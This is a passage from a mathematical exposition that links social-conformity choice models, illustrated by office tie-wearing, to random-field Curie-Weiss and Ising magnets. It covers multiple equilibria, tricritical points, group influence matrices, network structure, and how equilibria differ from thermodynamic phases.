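As before, a small majority can sway only people who are close to indifferent, and there are fewer of them when people have fixed private types. With $\beta\varepsilon = 1$, the density of nearly indifferent people in an even split is 42% of what it would be without types, so conformity must be 2.38 times as strong to make up for it.

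### Gradual and abrupt appearance

The slope at $m = 0$ shows when the even split becomes unstable, but it doesn't show whether the new majority starts small. That depends on how the response curve bends. Write $T$ for $\tanh(\beta\varepsilon)$. The terms with even powers of $m$ cancel between the two types, and up to third order

$$R(m) \approx (1 - T^2)\left[\beta J m - \frac{1 - 3T^2}{3}\,(\beta J m)^3\right].$$

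If $T^2$ is below $1/3$, the cubic term is negative and the curve flattens away from the origin. When its slope at the origin rises just above 1, the curve goes above the diagonal and then bends back to cross it close to $m = 0$. The new equilibria therefore move away from $m = 0$ gradually, as in the model without types.

If $T^2$ is above $1/3$, the cubic term is positive and the curve steepens as it leaves the origin. It can start below the diagonal, with a slope slightly less than 1, and cross it a little further out. Since $R$ never exceeds 1, the curve must cross the diagonal again before the right-hand edge. This gives two positive equilibria, two negative ones by symmetry, and the mixed equilibrium, which is still stable.

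The dividing case is $T^2 = 1/3$, or

$$\beta\varepsilon = 0.658, \qquad \beta J = \cosh^2(\beta\varepsilon) = \tfrac32, \qquad \frac{\varepsilon}{J} = 0.439 .$$

Here the cubic term vanishes, and the majority grows as the fourth root of the distance from the threshold, which is faster than a square root when that distance is small. At $\beta J = 1.51$, $m$ is already 0.36, so 68% of the office agree.

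Physicists call this dividing case a tricritical point, and Aharony's *Tricritical points in systems with random fields* (1978) describes one that separates continuous from abrupt transitions. For the magnet with two equally likely fields, Löwe and colleagues and Kabluchko and Löwe (2023), in *Propagation of Chaos in the Random Field Curie-Weiss Model*, put it at the same ratio of 0.439, although they count only phases, not all equilibria. Checking the sign of the cubic term also works in more complicated magnets. *Tricritical Points in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model* (de Araújo, Nobre and da Costa, 2000) applies this test to a magnet whose couplings and fields both vary at random.

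The dividing value $1/3$ can also be explained by adding each person's type and momentary shock into one total taste for or against ties. Since people respond only to the average choice, $m$ depends only on the distribution of this total. When $T^2$ is at most $1/3$, the density of total tastes has a single peak at indifference. When $T^2$ is larger, the density has two peaks, one on each side of indifference, with a dip between them. An office with strong types therefore has the same equilibrium values of $m$ as an office of identical people whose shocks have a two-peaked distribution, and such a distribution allows more than three equilibria.

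### How the count changes as conformity grows

The third-order expansion is reliable only near $m = 0$. To count all the equilibria, it helps to ask how much conformity a given majority needs. Let $t = 2\beta J m$, which is the advantage that the majority gives to its own option, measured against the noise. Adding the two tanh functions turns the equilibrium equation into

$$m = \frac{\sinh t}{\cosh t + \cosh(2\beta\varepsilon)} .$$

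Substituting $m = t/(2\beta J)$ and solving for $\beta J$ gives

$$\beta J = K(t) = \frac{t\,\big(\cosh t + \cosh(2\beta\varepsilon)\big)}{2\sinh t} .$$

For a particular $\beta J$, there are as many positive equilibria as there are positive values of $t$ with $K(t) = \beta J$. Near $t = 0$, $K$ starts from $\cosh^2(\beta\varepsilon)$, the value at which the mixed equilibrium loses stability, and for large $t$ it grows without limit. Differentiating shows that $K$ is rising at $t$ exactly when

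$$\frac{\sinh t\cosh t - t}{t\cosh t - \sinh t} > \cosh(2\beta\varepsilon).$$

The left side starts at 2 and always increases, because its numerator and denominator are power series with positive coefficients and the ratios of corresponding coefficients (2, 4, 10.7 and so on) keep growing. The condition $\cosh(2\beta\varepsilon) \le 2$ is the same as $\beta\varepsilon \le 0.658$.

With weak types, $K$ rises from the start, so the office has one equilibrium up to the threshold and three beyond it. With strong types, $K$ falls to a single minimum and then keeps rising. As $J$ grows, the number of equilibria goes from one to five when $\beta J$ reaches that minimum, and from five to three when $\beta J$ reaches $\cosh^2(\beta\varepsilon)$.

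| $\beta\varepsilon$ | $\beta J$ | Equilibria | Share in the largest possible majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0, ±0.32 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0, ±0.72 | 86% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.1 | 0, ±0.43, ±0.77 | 88% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0, ±0.29, ±0.84 | 92% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0, ±0.93 | 97% |

For $\beta\varepsilon = 0.5$ the change comes at $\beta J = 1.27$. For $\beta\varepsilon = 1$ there are five equilibria between $\beta J = 2.04$ and 2.38. Collet and colleagues found the lower edge of this region numerically, but it can also be written explicitly as $K = t^2/\big(2(t\coth t - 1)\big)$, where $t$ is the value that makes the two sides of the inequality above equal. For $\beta\varepsilon = 1$ this is $t = 2.52$, and the new equilibria appear at $m = \pm 0.62$. As $\beta J$ rises, each splits into a stable equilibrium that moves outwards and an unstable one that moves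 towards $m = 0$. At $\beta J = 2.38$ the unstable pair reaches $m = 0$ and merges with the mixed equilibrium, which becomes unstable.

At $\beta J = 2.2$ the tipping points lie at $m = \pm 0.29$. If 70 people in an office of 100 wear ties, the number rises to 92, but if 60 do, it falls to 50. In the upper equilibrium, nearly everyone who likes ties wears one, and so do 85% of those who dislike them. As a result, 57% of the office dress according to their own taste, compared with 88% in the mixed equilibrium.

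Within this range, the split in the office depends on its history. Suppose $\beta\varepsilon = 1$ and the wish to conform slowly strengthens. The office stays evenly split until $\beta J = 2.38$, then moves to a majority of about 95%. If the wish to conform weakens again, the majority shrinks to 81% by $\beta J = 2.04$ and then collapses to an even split. With weak types, the majority would be the same size at a given $\beta J$ whether the wish to conform was strengthening or weakening.

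The mixed equilibrium in this range is stable, but a small imbalance between the types can remove it. At $\beta\varepsilon = 1$ and $\beta J = 2.2$, an office with 51 people who like ties and 49 who dislike them has no mixed equilibrium, and more than 90% of the office ends up in ties. Such imbalances are normal if people acquire their types at random. They also make large, slow fluctuations develop faster at the threshold itself. Collet and colleagues show that in a population of $N$ people these fluctuations develop over a time proportional to $N^{1/4}$, compared with $N^{1/2}$ when people are identical. For 10,000 people these are 10 and 100 units of time, apart from constant factors.

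### Less noise instead of more conformity

Without types, halving the noise has the same effect on choices as doubling the wish to conform. With types, the effects differ because a larger $J$ strengthens only the influence of the majority, while a larger $\beta$ strengthens the influence of both the majority and the private type relative to the noise.

With $\varepsilon/J$ fixed at 0.3, the even split is unstable when $\beta J > \cosh^2(0.3\,\beta J)$. As the noise falls, this condition starts to hold at $\beta J = 1.12$ and fails again at 4.7, because the right side eventually grows exponentially. The number of equilibria therefore goes from one to three to five, and the even split is stable at first, then unstable, then stable again.

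| $\beta J$ | Number of equilibria | Share following their taste in an even split | Extra ties when people expect one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65% | 0.92 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 82% | 1.49 |
| 5 | 5 | 95% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 5 | 99.8% | 0.10 |

The last column shows why stability returns. In an evenly split office there is no majority to follow, so people dress according to their own taste and that morning's shocks. A slight majority can sway someone who dislikes ties only on a morning when the shocks favour a tie by about as much as the person dislikes it. When there is a lot of noise, many people are in that position, but a slight majority has little effect compared with the other influences on them. With moderate noise, enough people can still be swayed, and the majority matters enough to them, to set off a chain of switches. With little noise, almost nobody can be swayed. The weight of the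 majority relative to the noise grows in proportion to $\beta$, but the number of people it can sway falls roughly as $e^{-2\beta\varepsilon}$.

Once a majority is large enough that $Jm$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, it outweighs even an opposing type, and less noise makes people follow it more reliably. Low noise therefore stabilises both unanimity and the even split. The tipping point between them moves outwards as the noise falls, from 55% in ties at $\beta J = 5$ to 62% at $\beta J = 10$ and 65% in the limit without noise, as in the first table.

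The way the number of equilibria changes as noise falls depends on the ratio $\varepsilon/J$. Below 0.439 the number goes from one to three to five, as in the example. Between 0.439 and 0.448 it goes from one to five, then to three, and back to five. Between 0.448 and 1 it goes directly from one to five, and the even split never loses its stability. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $J$, the even split is the only equilibrium at every level of noise.

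Stronger tastes can also make the even split stable again while the noise and the wish to conform stay the same. At $\beta J = 2$, 98% of the office make the same choice if there are no types. With types, the even split becomes stable again when $\beta\varepsilon$ reaches 0.88, but majorities remain possible until $\beta\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.97. Between these values, the office may settle on either a majority or an even split, depending on where it starts. Collet and colleagues describe the same dependence for the polarisation of opinions. Above 0.97, the office returns to an even split from any starting point.

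## Do the results depend on how types are distributed and on who responds to whom?

As long as everyone responds to the office-wide average, tastes affect a one-shot equilibrium only through the distribution of the sum of type and momentary shock. The height of that distribution's peak determines how much conformity is needed for several equilibria to exist, and the number of peaks limits how many equilibria there can be. Changing who responds to whom can alter the results more. If people respond mainly to their own department, two departments in one building can keep opposite dress norms. In a magnet whose spins interact only with their neighbours on a two-dimensional grid, random fields, however weak, destroy the overall majority that would survive in the Curie-Weiss model.

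### Type and shock as one taste

Let a private type $\varepsilon_i$ now take any value, not only $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. A person's total taste for ties is

$$\theta_i = \varepsilon_i - \tfrac12 u_i ,$$

where $u_i$ is, as before, the shock in favour of no tie minus the shock in favour of a tie. Person $i$ wears a tie if $h + Jm + \theta_i$ is positive. If $F$ is the distribution function of total tastes and $f$ their density, then

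$$R(m) = 1 - 2F(-h - Jm), \qquad R'(m) = 2J f(-h - Jm).$$

The density on the right measures how many people are just indifferent when the expected average is $m$. (The earlier formula for shocks alone had a 4 in place of the 2 because it used the density of $u$, which is half as high as the density of $u/2$.)

If $2Jf$ never exceeds 1, the response curve is never steeper than the diagonal and crosses it only once. The equilibrium is therefore unique, whatever the common bias, when

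$$J \le \frac{1}{2\max f} .$$

A density with a flat top is a small exception, since it allows a whole range of equilibria when $J$ is exactly at the limit. In *Discrete Choices under Social Influence*, Gordon, Nadal and colleagues (2007) derive the condition for options coded 1 and 0. This coding doubles the value of the conformity strength, so the threshold becomes $1/\max f$. Above the limit, there is always a bias that produces several equilibria. If the bias is set so that the people at the peak of the density are indifferent at equilibrium, the response curve crosses the diagonal from below at that point, so it must cross again on each side.

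For logistic shocks without types, the peak of $f$ is $\beta/2$ and the condition becomes $\beta J \le 1$, the Curie-Weiss threshold. For normally distributed types with standard deviation $\sigma$ and no shocks, the peak is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ and the threshold is $J = \sigma\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about $1.25\sigma$. At $J = 1.5\sigma$, an office with these types can settle with 86% of people making the same choice.

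The standard deviation alone is a poor guide to the threshold, because a small group of nearly indifferent people can lower it a great deal. Suppose 90% of a large office have tastes spread evenly between −2 and 2, and the other 10% have tastes spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. The density at zero is 0.725, so several equilibria exist once $J$ exceeds 0.69. If tastes were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, $J$ would have to exceed 1.37. But the equilibria can be close together. At $J = 0.8$, they have 42%, 50% and 58% of people wearing ties, and someone counting ties could easily miss the difference.

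Gordon and colleagues give three conditions for a population with fixed tastes and no shocks to have the same equilibria as a population of identical people with shocks. The distribution of fixed tastes must match that of the shocks, the people with shocks must respond repeatedly to their estimate of the average, and the population must be infinitely large. Gordon and colleagues also correct McFadden's argument that a person who draws new tastes for every choice is formally equivalent to a series of people drawn from a population with fixed tastes. The equivalence generally fails when people influence each other and choose repeatedly, because each person's payoffs shift with what the others did.

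Watching individuals over time also distinguishes the two populations. In an evenly split office with fixed tastes, the same people wear ties every day. If people differ only in their shocks, half the office switches between tie and no tie from one day to the next.

### The shape of the region with several equilibria

Gordon and colleagues map the equilibria on a diagram with conformity on one axis and the common bias on the other, both measured in standard deviations of taste. Equilibria appear or vanish in pairs where the response curve touches the diagonal, so its slope there is 1. If $\theta$ is the taste of the indifferent person at such a point, then

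$$J = \frac{1}{2f(\theta)}, \qquad h = -\theta - J\big(1 - 2F(\theta)\big).$$

Letting $\theta$ run through all possible tastes traces the boundary of the region with several equilibria.

The shape of the region with multiple equilibria can be found by comparing the density of types with a horizontal line at height $1/(2J)$. When conformity is weak, the line lies above the density and there is one equilibrium. The line falls as $J$ grows. If the density has a single peak, the line first touches it there and then crosses it at two points, one on each side. Each crossing gives one edge of the region, which is a wedge that starts at a sharp tip and widens as $J$ grows. Inside the wedge there are two stable equilibria and an unstable one.

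The slope of each edge is $-m$, where $m$ is the equilibrium that disappears there. Raising $J$ slightly adds $m$ times the increase to everyone's pull towards a tie, and an equal and opposite change in the bias cancels it. For every smooth density with one peak, the width of the wedge near its tip grows as the 3/2 power of the distance from the threshold, so doubling that distance makes the wedge about 2.8 times as wide.

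Both edges of the wedge leave the tip in the same direction, and that direction determines whether a majority appears gradually. If the density is symmetric, the tip lies at $h = 0$ and points along the line of zero bias, so raising $J$ without a bias leads into the wedge through the tip. If the density is skewed, raising $J$ alone normally crosses one edge at some distance from the tip, and the new pair of equilibria appears away from the office's current equilibrium.

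In a triangular density that Gordon and colleagues use, the average taste is zero, but the most common taste is a dislike of ties of one standard deviation, and a few people like ties very much. The tip of the region with several equilibria lies at $J = 1.15\sigma$ and a bias of $0.25\sigma$ in favour of ties. There, the bias and a majority of 83% in ties together offset the dislike of people with the most common taste, which makes them indifferent. Without a bias, several equilibria need $J = 1.49\sigma$. At that value, about 22% of the office wear ties in the existing equilibrium, and a new pair of equilibria appears at 90%.

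Gordon and colleagues study markets, where the bias is the average willingness to pay minus the price. Inside the wedge, a firm that raises its price slowly can lose most of its customers at once, and returning to the old price does not bring them back. The coding of the options also affects welfare. Someone who doesn't buy gets nothing however many others buy, so the equilibrium with more buyers leaves no customer worse off. In the office, by contrast, people without ties also gain when more colleagues go without one.

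If tastes have an upper and a lower limit, the diagram gains two lines that mark where unanimity becomes possible. With the triangular density, tastes run from $-1.79\sigma$ to $2.79\sigma$. Without a bias, everyone can wear a tie once $J$ reaches $1.79\sigma$, but everyone can go without one only once $J$ reaches $2.79\sigma$, because even the person who most likes ties has to conform. With unbounded tastes, a few people always dissent. Very heavy tails change little. Gordon and colleagues work through a density whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and they find the same wedge, because the argument depends only on the peak and on how the density falls on either side of it.

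A density of types with several peaks changes the phase diagram, because each peak creates its own wedge and the wedges can overlap. Across all biases, the number of stable equilibrium levels is one more than the number of separate stretches where the density exceeds $1/(2J)$. When $J$ is large enough that $1/(2J)$ falls below the dip between two peaks, their stretches merge and the stable level between them disappears.

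The office with two equally common types is such a case. With $\beta\varepsilon = 1$, the density's peak height corresponds to $\beta J = 1.86$, while without a bias the extra equilibria appeared only at 2.04. Between these values, several equilibria exist only with a suitable bias. At $\beta J = 1.95$, for example, $\beta h$ has to lie between about 0.056 and 0.072. The dip corresponds to $\beta J = 2.38$, where the even split loses its stability. If the density falls to zero between the peaks, as it does for two types without shocks, the line never falls below the dip and the even split stays stable however strong conformity is.

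### Unequal numbers of each type

Hadjiagapiou (2013), in *The random field Ising model with an asymmetric trimodal probability distribution*, studies a magnet in which a share $p$ of the spins have a field in one direction, a share $q$ in the other, and the rest none. For the office, the equation is

$$m = p\tanh\big(\beta(Jm + \varepsilon)\big) + q\tanh\big(\beta(Jm - \varepsilon)\big) + (1 - p - q)\tanh(\beta J m).$$

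Neutral employees fill the dip between the two peaks in the distribution of types. With $\beta\varepsilon = 1$ and equal numbers of both types, the even split loses stability at $\beta J = 1.77$ if a quarter of employees are neutral, compared with 2.38 if none are. As $\beta J$ rises past 1.77, the majority grows gradually instead of appearing abruptly.

When $p$ and $q$ differ, $m = 0$ is no longer an equilibrium. Hadjiagapiou restores it by adding a uniform field that offsets the imbalance. In an office where 60% like ties and 40% dislike them, with $\beta\varepsilon = 1$, the required field is $\beta h = -0.34$, which could represent a manager who complains about ties. The model still behaves differently than with equal numbers. As $\beta J$ rises to 1.70, a pair of equilibria appears near 24% in ties, although the even split stays stable until 2.02.

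Unequal shares leave a term in $m^2$ in the expansion of the response curve, which favours a majority on one side, so new equilibria appear at a distance from the even split even with the offsetting bias. Hadjiagapiou finds one or two tricritical points for various shares, using the same test on the cubic term as in the balanced case. When the shares differ, however, a nonzero magnetisation usually has lower free energy than zero magnetisation at these points, so they do not separate gradual from abrupt transitions as the tricritical point in the balanced case does. A majority therefore grows gradually from an even split only in balanced populations.

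Some people may not respond to others at all. Opoku, Edusei and Ansah (2018), in *Phase Transition in Conditional Curie-Weiss Model*, fix a share $s$ of the population permanently on one option and a share $r$ on the other. The remaining people behave like a Curie-Weiss population in which conformity is weaker by the factor $1 - s - r$ and the committed people add a bias of $J(s - r)$. The threshold rises to

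$$\beta J = \frac{1}{1 - s - r} .$$

If 55 people in an office of 100 always wear ties and 5 never do, there can be several equilibria only if $\beta J > 2.5$. At $\beta J = 3$, and with a bias of $-0.5J$ to offset the influence of the committed people, the office can settle with either 88 or 62 people wearing ties. Most people wear ties in both cases, so the transition changes only the size of the majority.

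### Groups that influence each other unequally

Colleagues don't all count equally. Volpe divides the population into groups and lets $J_{k\ell}$ be the strength with which members of group $k$ respond to the average choice of group $\ell$. The numbers form a matrix, which need not be symmetric, and a negative entry means that group $k$ wants to differ from group $\ell$. With logistic shocks and no bias, an equilibrium is a list of group averages that satisfies

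$$m^k = \tanh\Big(\beta\sum_\ell J_{k\ell}\,m^\ell\Big) \quad\text{for every group } k.$$

Stability now depends on how a disturbance spreads between groups. If the average in group $\ell$ moves slightly, the average in group $k$ responds in the next round by

$$D_{k\ell} = \beta\big(1 - (m^k)^2\big)J_{k\ell}$$

times as much. Certain patterns of disturbance across the groups keep their proportions from one round to the next, apart from a change of scale, and the eigenvalues of $D$ are the factors by which they grow or shrink. Volpe proves that an equilibrium is stable if the largest eigenvalue in absolute value is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. With one group, this is the old test on the slope of the response curve.

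Suppose people in two equally large departments, sales and engineering, respond to their own department with $\beta J = 1.5$ and to the other with 0.2. At the even split, the eigenvalues are $1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7$ and $1.5 - 0.2 = 1.3$. Both exceed 1, so small majorities grow whether the departments lean the same way or opposite ways. The whole building can settle at 96% or 4% in ties. It can also settle with 88% of one department and 12% of the other in ties, which is stable even though people in each department would slightly prefer to match the other.

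This example has nine equilibria, of which four are stable. The total is odd, as Volpe's result on the number of equilibria requires. Each equilibrium can be given the value $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of the determinant of $I - D$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Except in borderline cases, a theorem from topology implies that these values add up to 1, so there is one more $+1$ than $-1$ and the total is odd. Every stable equilibrium has the value $+1$, so if there are several, there must also be unstable ones. In the office, the four stable equilibria and the even split have the value $+1$, and the four tipping points have the value $-1$.

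Now suppose people dislike dressing like the other department, with 0.8 within a department and −0.7 across. Relabelling the engineers' choices, so that "no tie" counts as +1, turns −0.7 into 0.7 and gives a conformist population with $\beta J = 1.5$. In equilibrium, 93% of one department and 7% of the other wear ties. The building as a whole is evenly split, so someone who looked only at the total might conclude that nobody cares what others wear.

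Such relabelling works whenever the product of the influences along a chain that returns to its starting group is never negative. Volpe shows that under this condition, and some weaker ones, several stable equilibria exist if and only if there is an unstable one. But welfare becomes harder to judge. In Volpe's example, two groups would each benefit from a vaccine, but each wants to differ from the other. If these wishes are strong, most of the first group takes the vaccine in one equilibrium, and most of the second group takes it in the other. A policy that raises uptake in one group then lowers it in the other.

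If engineers want to dress like salespeople and salespeople want to dress unlike engineers, relabelling the choices does not help. With influence strengths of 1.5 and −1.5 between departments and none within them, the even split is the only equilibrium, and it is unstable if everyone reconsiders at once. Engineering adopts ties, sales drops them, engineering then drops them too, and so on. As with anti-conformity, the outcome depends on timing, and the swings die out if at most 60% of people reconsider in each round. If people also conform to their own department with $\beta J = 1.2$, the cycle continues however few people reconsider in each round.

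Volpe also finds that the equilibrium is always unique and stable in two situations. In the first, influence runs in one direction only, as when clerks copy managers who ignore them, and nobody responds to their own group. In the second, all influences are weak. In the present notation, it is enough that the absolute values of the influences on each group add up to less than $1/(2\max f_k)$, where $f_k$ is the density of tastes in that group.

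### When people respond only to some others

Most employees see only some of their colleagues, but this doesn't change the average decision if they see enough of them. Löwe, Schubert and Vermet (2019), in *Multi-group binary choice with social interaction and a random communication structure*, connect pairs of people at random, more often within a group than between two groups. They prove that, if the network is dense enough, each group has the same average decision as under full contact, with the interaction strengths adjusted for how often the groups meet. In an evenly split population, the average a person sees typically differs from the true one by about 0.03 with 1,000 random contacts and by 0.32 with ten.

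When each person responds to only a few others, the results depend on who responds to whom. Let $J$ now be the total value of matching one's contacts when they all agree, with each contact contributing an equal share, and consider a magnet without random fields.

| Who interacts with whom | $\beta J$ at the magnet's transition |
|---|---|
| a row, two neighbours each | no transition |
| a square grid, four neighbours each | 1.76 |
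| a random network, three contacts each | 1.65 |
| a random network, four contacts each | 1.39 |
| a random network, ten contacts each | 1.12 |
| everyone with everyone | 1 |

In a row of desks, a stretch of people who disagree with the rest creates the same amount of conflict however long it is, because only the people at its two ends disagree with a neighbour. With any noise, such breaks between neighbours occur throughout the row, about one every 21 desks at $\beta J = 3$, and the correlation between two people's choices falls to zero as the distance between them grows. On a square grid, a dissenting patch conflicts with its surroundings along its whole edge, so large patches are rare when there is little noise. This is why a two-dimensional sheet can magnetise, as Peierls showed.

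In Lars Onsager's exact solution for the square grid, the majority grows as the eighth root of the distance from the threshold, rather than as the square root, as it does under full contact. One per cent above the threshold, 84% agree on the grid, compared with 59% under full contact.

In a random network, a person's contacts are mostly strangers to each other. If everyone has $d$ contacts, influence spreads to $d - 1$ new people at each step and weakens by the factor $\tanh(\beta J/d)$, so the transition comes where $(d-1)\tanh(\beta J/d) = 1$. Dembo and Montanari count random networks with equal numbers of contacts as mean-field models, like the Curie-Weiss model, because these networks have no geometry. They exclude lattices. Prodromidis and Sly (2026), in *Distribution of the magnetization of the critical Ising model*, prove that the sum of all $n$ spins on such a random network is typically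 of order $n^{3/4}$ at the transition, as in the Curie-Weiss model. For 10,000 people, the average choice then typically differs from zero by something like 0.1.

If people differ in how many contacts they have and each contact has the same weight, well-connected people lower the threshold. *Conviction versus Conformity in a Random-Field Ising Electorate* (Romero, 2026) recalls from earlier work that the threshold depends on $\langle k^2\rangle/\langle k\rangle$ rather than on the mean number of contacts $\langle k\rangle$. If half the people have 2 contacts and half have 18, the mean is 10 but the ratio is 16.4, because a randomly chosen contact is usually someone with 18.

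### Random types among neighbours

In 1975 the physicists Yoseph Imry and Shang-keng Ma predicted that random fields, the equivalent of private types, destroy the majority on a two-dimensional grid. Reversing an $L \times L$ patch of spins inside a large majority breaks agreement along the patch's edge, which raises the energy by $2JL$. The random fields inside the patch don't cancel exactly. Their sum is typically about $\varepsilon L$ in one direction or the other, so reversing the patch can lower the energy by about $2\varepsilon L$. The ratio of this decrease to the increase at the edge is $\varepsilon/J$ at every patch size. However small the ratio is, there is some chance at each scale that the fields are strong enough to reverse a patch, and a large enough grid contains many scales. In three dimensions the increase grows as $L^2$ and the decrease only as $L^{3/2}$, so large patches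 stay aligned with the majority when the fields are weak.

Michael Aizenman and Jan Wehr proved the two-dimensional part in 1990. Chatterjee's *On the decay of correlations in the random field Ising model* (2017) describes one consequence. If everyone on the edge of a town has to wear a tie, people at the centre may be more likely to wear one than if nobody on the edge did. With random fields, this difference shrinks to zero as the town grows, at every level of noise. The paper gave the first proven rate for this at all noise levels, but the rate is extremely slow, $1/\sqrt{\log\log n}$ at distance $n$ from the edge.

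Aizenman and Peled (2018), in *A power-law upper bound on the correlations*, improved the bound on the edge's influence to a negative power of the distance from the edge. Aizenman, Harel and Peled (2019), in *Exponential decay of correlations in the 2D random field Ising model*, showed that this influence falls exponentially. Because the edge's influence vanishes with distance, the average no longer jumps when a common bias changes sign, as it would on the grid without types.

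Even so, agreement in a real town still extends over some distance, which grows very fast as the types weaken, and a town smaller than this distance can look united. *Long range order for random field Ising and Potts models* (Ding and Zhuang, 2021) gives a lower bound on the distance at low noise that matches the known upper bound. It also gives a simple proof that in three or more dimensions an overall majority survives when types are weak and noise is low. According to *A phase transition for the two-dimensional random field Ising/FK-Ising model* (2025), later work extended this to every noise level below the critical level of the model without private types. The all-to-all model behaves the same way, with a small $\varepsilon$ shifting the threshold only slightly. In that model, a dissenting group can't shield its members from the majority, because each of them still responds to the whole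 population.

These results concern the magnet's phases, but a game without noise can have several equilibria on any network. If $\varepsilon < J$, a person whose neighbours all wear ties wears one too, whatever their type, so everyone wearing a tie and no one wearing one are both equilibria, even in a row. Someone whose two neighbours dress differently follows their own taste, so blocks of people with ties can also alternate with blocks without, as long as the people at the ends of each block prefer what their block wears. With random types, the number of such equilibria grows exponentially with the length of the row.

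Noise does not remove the difference if people respond to what they expect of their neighbours. Suppose each person forms a correct expectation of each contact's choice and responds to the average of these expectations. If all expected choices are equal, the equation is again $m = \tanh(\beta Jm)$, so without types a row of desks has two stable lopsided equilibria when $\beta J > 1$. Treating each person as a separate group in Volpe's test gives the same threshold. In the magnet, each spin responds to its neighbours' actual states, so one neighbour's chance deviation passes down the line.

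For random types on random networks, the evidence is more mixed. Romero reviews theory for tree-like networks without noise, in which an abrupt jump occurs if everyone has at least four contacts and types vary little. Romero also studied an electorate with types based on survey estimates of how strongly party loyalty affects votes. About a quarter of the voters had almost no preference. Romero computed the lowest-energy configuration as types became stronger relative to social ties, exactly for up to 180 voters and approximately for up to 720.

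In the all-to-all version, the majority collapses in a cascade. The strongest supporters of the minority party return to their own preference, which weakens the majority's pull on the next strongest, and so on. On the networks the change was gradual, because voters with different contacts feel different pulls, and the best-connected voters were the last to follow their own preference. The all-to-all theory still predicted the changeover point to within 5% to 33% when no more than a fifth of ties were antagonistic, meaning that the two people prefer to disagree. The change did not become sharper in larger networks. Romero points out that this doesn't rule out a transition, since the study measured the share of the energy that comes from types, which can vary smoothly through a transition.

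Antagonistic ties also reduce how much influence each additional contact adds. When 5% of ties were antagonistic, raising the average number of contacts from about 4 to 12 more than tripled the strength of types needed to balance social influence, from 0.46 to 1.53 in Romero's units. When half were antagonistic, the same increase only about doubled it, from 0.39 to 0.76. The influences of contacts who pull in random directions largely cancel out, so their combined influence grows roughly as the square root of their number.

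## Is an equilibrium of the choice model the same thing as a phase of the magnet?

Every phase is an equilibrium, but many equilibria, including stable ones, are not phases. An equilibrium only requires that the average choice match what people expected. A phase must also have the lowest free energy, and no individual's choice depends on how free energies compare. For example, without noise, everyone wearing a tie because everyone else does is an equilibrium as long as $\varepsilon$ is below $J$, but the magnet has no majority once $\varepsilon$ reaches $J/2$.

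### The free energy

For a population with private types, the free energy is

$$G(m) = \frac{\beta J m^2}{2} - \mathrm{E}\big[\ln\cosh\big(\beta(Jm + \varepsilon_i)\big)\big],$$

where E averages over the types. A common bias $h$ adds to every type. Differentiating gives

$$G'(m) = \beta J\big(m - R(m)\big),$$

because the derivative of $\ln\cosh$ is $\tanh$ and the average of the tanh terms is the response $R(m)$. The slope of $G$ is zero exactly where $m = R(m)$, so the stationary points of $G$ are the equilibria.

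The slope of $G$ also determines which equilibria are stable. Where people's responses exceed the average they expected, $G$ falls as $m$ rises, and the average moves up. Where responses fall short, the average moves down, and $G$ again decreases. The round-by-round process of the earlier sections therefore always moves toward lower $G$. Stable equilibria are the local minima of $G$, and tipping points are the local maxima between them.

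To see why the magnet favours the deepest valley, we need to know where $G$ comes from. Amaro de Matos, Patrick and Zagrebnov (1991), in *Random Infinite-Volume Gibbs States for the Curie-Weiss Random Field Ising Model*, use a standard trick that replaces the interaction between spins with a shared random number. If $S$ is the sum of the spins, the Gibbs probability contains the factor $e^{\beta J S^2/2N}$, and up to a constant

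$$e^{\beta J S^2/2N} \;\propto\; \int e^{-N\beta J y^2/2}\; e^{\beta J y S}\,dy .$$

For a fixed $y$, the second factor is the same as if the spins were independent, each subject only to a field $Jy$ plus its own local field. Summing over the two directions of every spin gives a probability density for $y$ proportional to $e^{-N G_N(y)}$, where $G_N$ is $G$ with the average taken over the $N$ actual types. The average spin differs from $y$ only by random noise of size $1/\sqrt{N\beta J}$, so in a large magnet both lie close to the lowest point of $G$.

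Small differences in $G$ matter because the exponent contains the factor $N$. If $G$ is 0.01 lower at one equilibrium than at another, a magnet of 1,000 spins is about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as likely to be near the first. The large-deviations theorem of Löwe and colleagues makes this precise for the actual average. The probability that the average is near a value $m$ falls exponentially with $N$, at a rate that the theorem gives explicitly. At each equilibrium, that rate is $G$ minus its minimum value.

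At $\beta J = 1.5$ and $\beta h = 0.1$, the office with a manager who praises ties has two stable equilibria, one with 95% in ties and one with 10%, and it can stay at either. But $G$ is $-0.203$ at the first and $-0.032$ at the second, so even with 100 spins the magnet is roughly 20 million times as likely to be near the first. Gantert, Löwe and Schnappinger (2026) recall in *When does propagation of chaos in the critical Curie-Weiss model stop?* that a nonzero uniform field leaves exactly one possible magnetisation as the number of spins grows.

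When one spin flips, the energy falls by exactly what a person in the same position would gain by switching. Game theorists call the energy with its sign reversed a potential. People who respond to one another's choices can settle in any valley of the energy. The Gibbs distribution, by contrast, weighs all $2^N$ configurations and puts almost all of the probability in the deepest valley. Random shocks can eventually move a real population from one valley to another, but the wait grows exponentially with the population's size.

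A shallower valley still affects the magnet's probabilities. In *Moderate Deviations for Random Field Curie-Weiss Models*, Löwe and Meiners (2012) condition on the magnet's average lying near a chosen local minimum of $G$. They find that the probability of a deviation falls off around a local minimum as it does around a global one, provided that the local minimum isn't too high above the lowest point relative to the width of its valley. Someone who saw the office only near one equilibrium couldn't tell from its day-to-day variation whether a deeper valley existed elsewhere.

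### The phases with two equally common types

For types $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$, Löwe and colleagues describe the phases completely. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $J/2$, $G$ is lowest at $m = 0$ at every level of noise, and the magnet never has a majority. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller, there is a critical value of $\beta J$ that depends only on $\varepsilon/J$. Below it the only phase is the even split, and above it there are two opposite majorities of equal size. The critical value is 1 when there are no types and rises with $\varepsilon/J$, growing without limit as $\varepsilon/J$ approaches one half.

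What happens at the critical value depends on the same ratio, 0.439, that separated gradual from abrupt changes in the equilibria.

- For $\varepsilon/J$ below 0.439, the transition is continuous. The minimum at $m = 0$ becomes flat, with $G$ rising as $m^4$ instead of $m^2$, and then splits into two.
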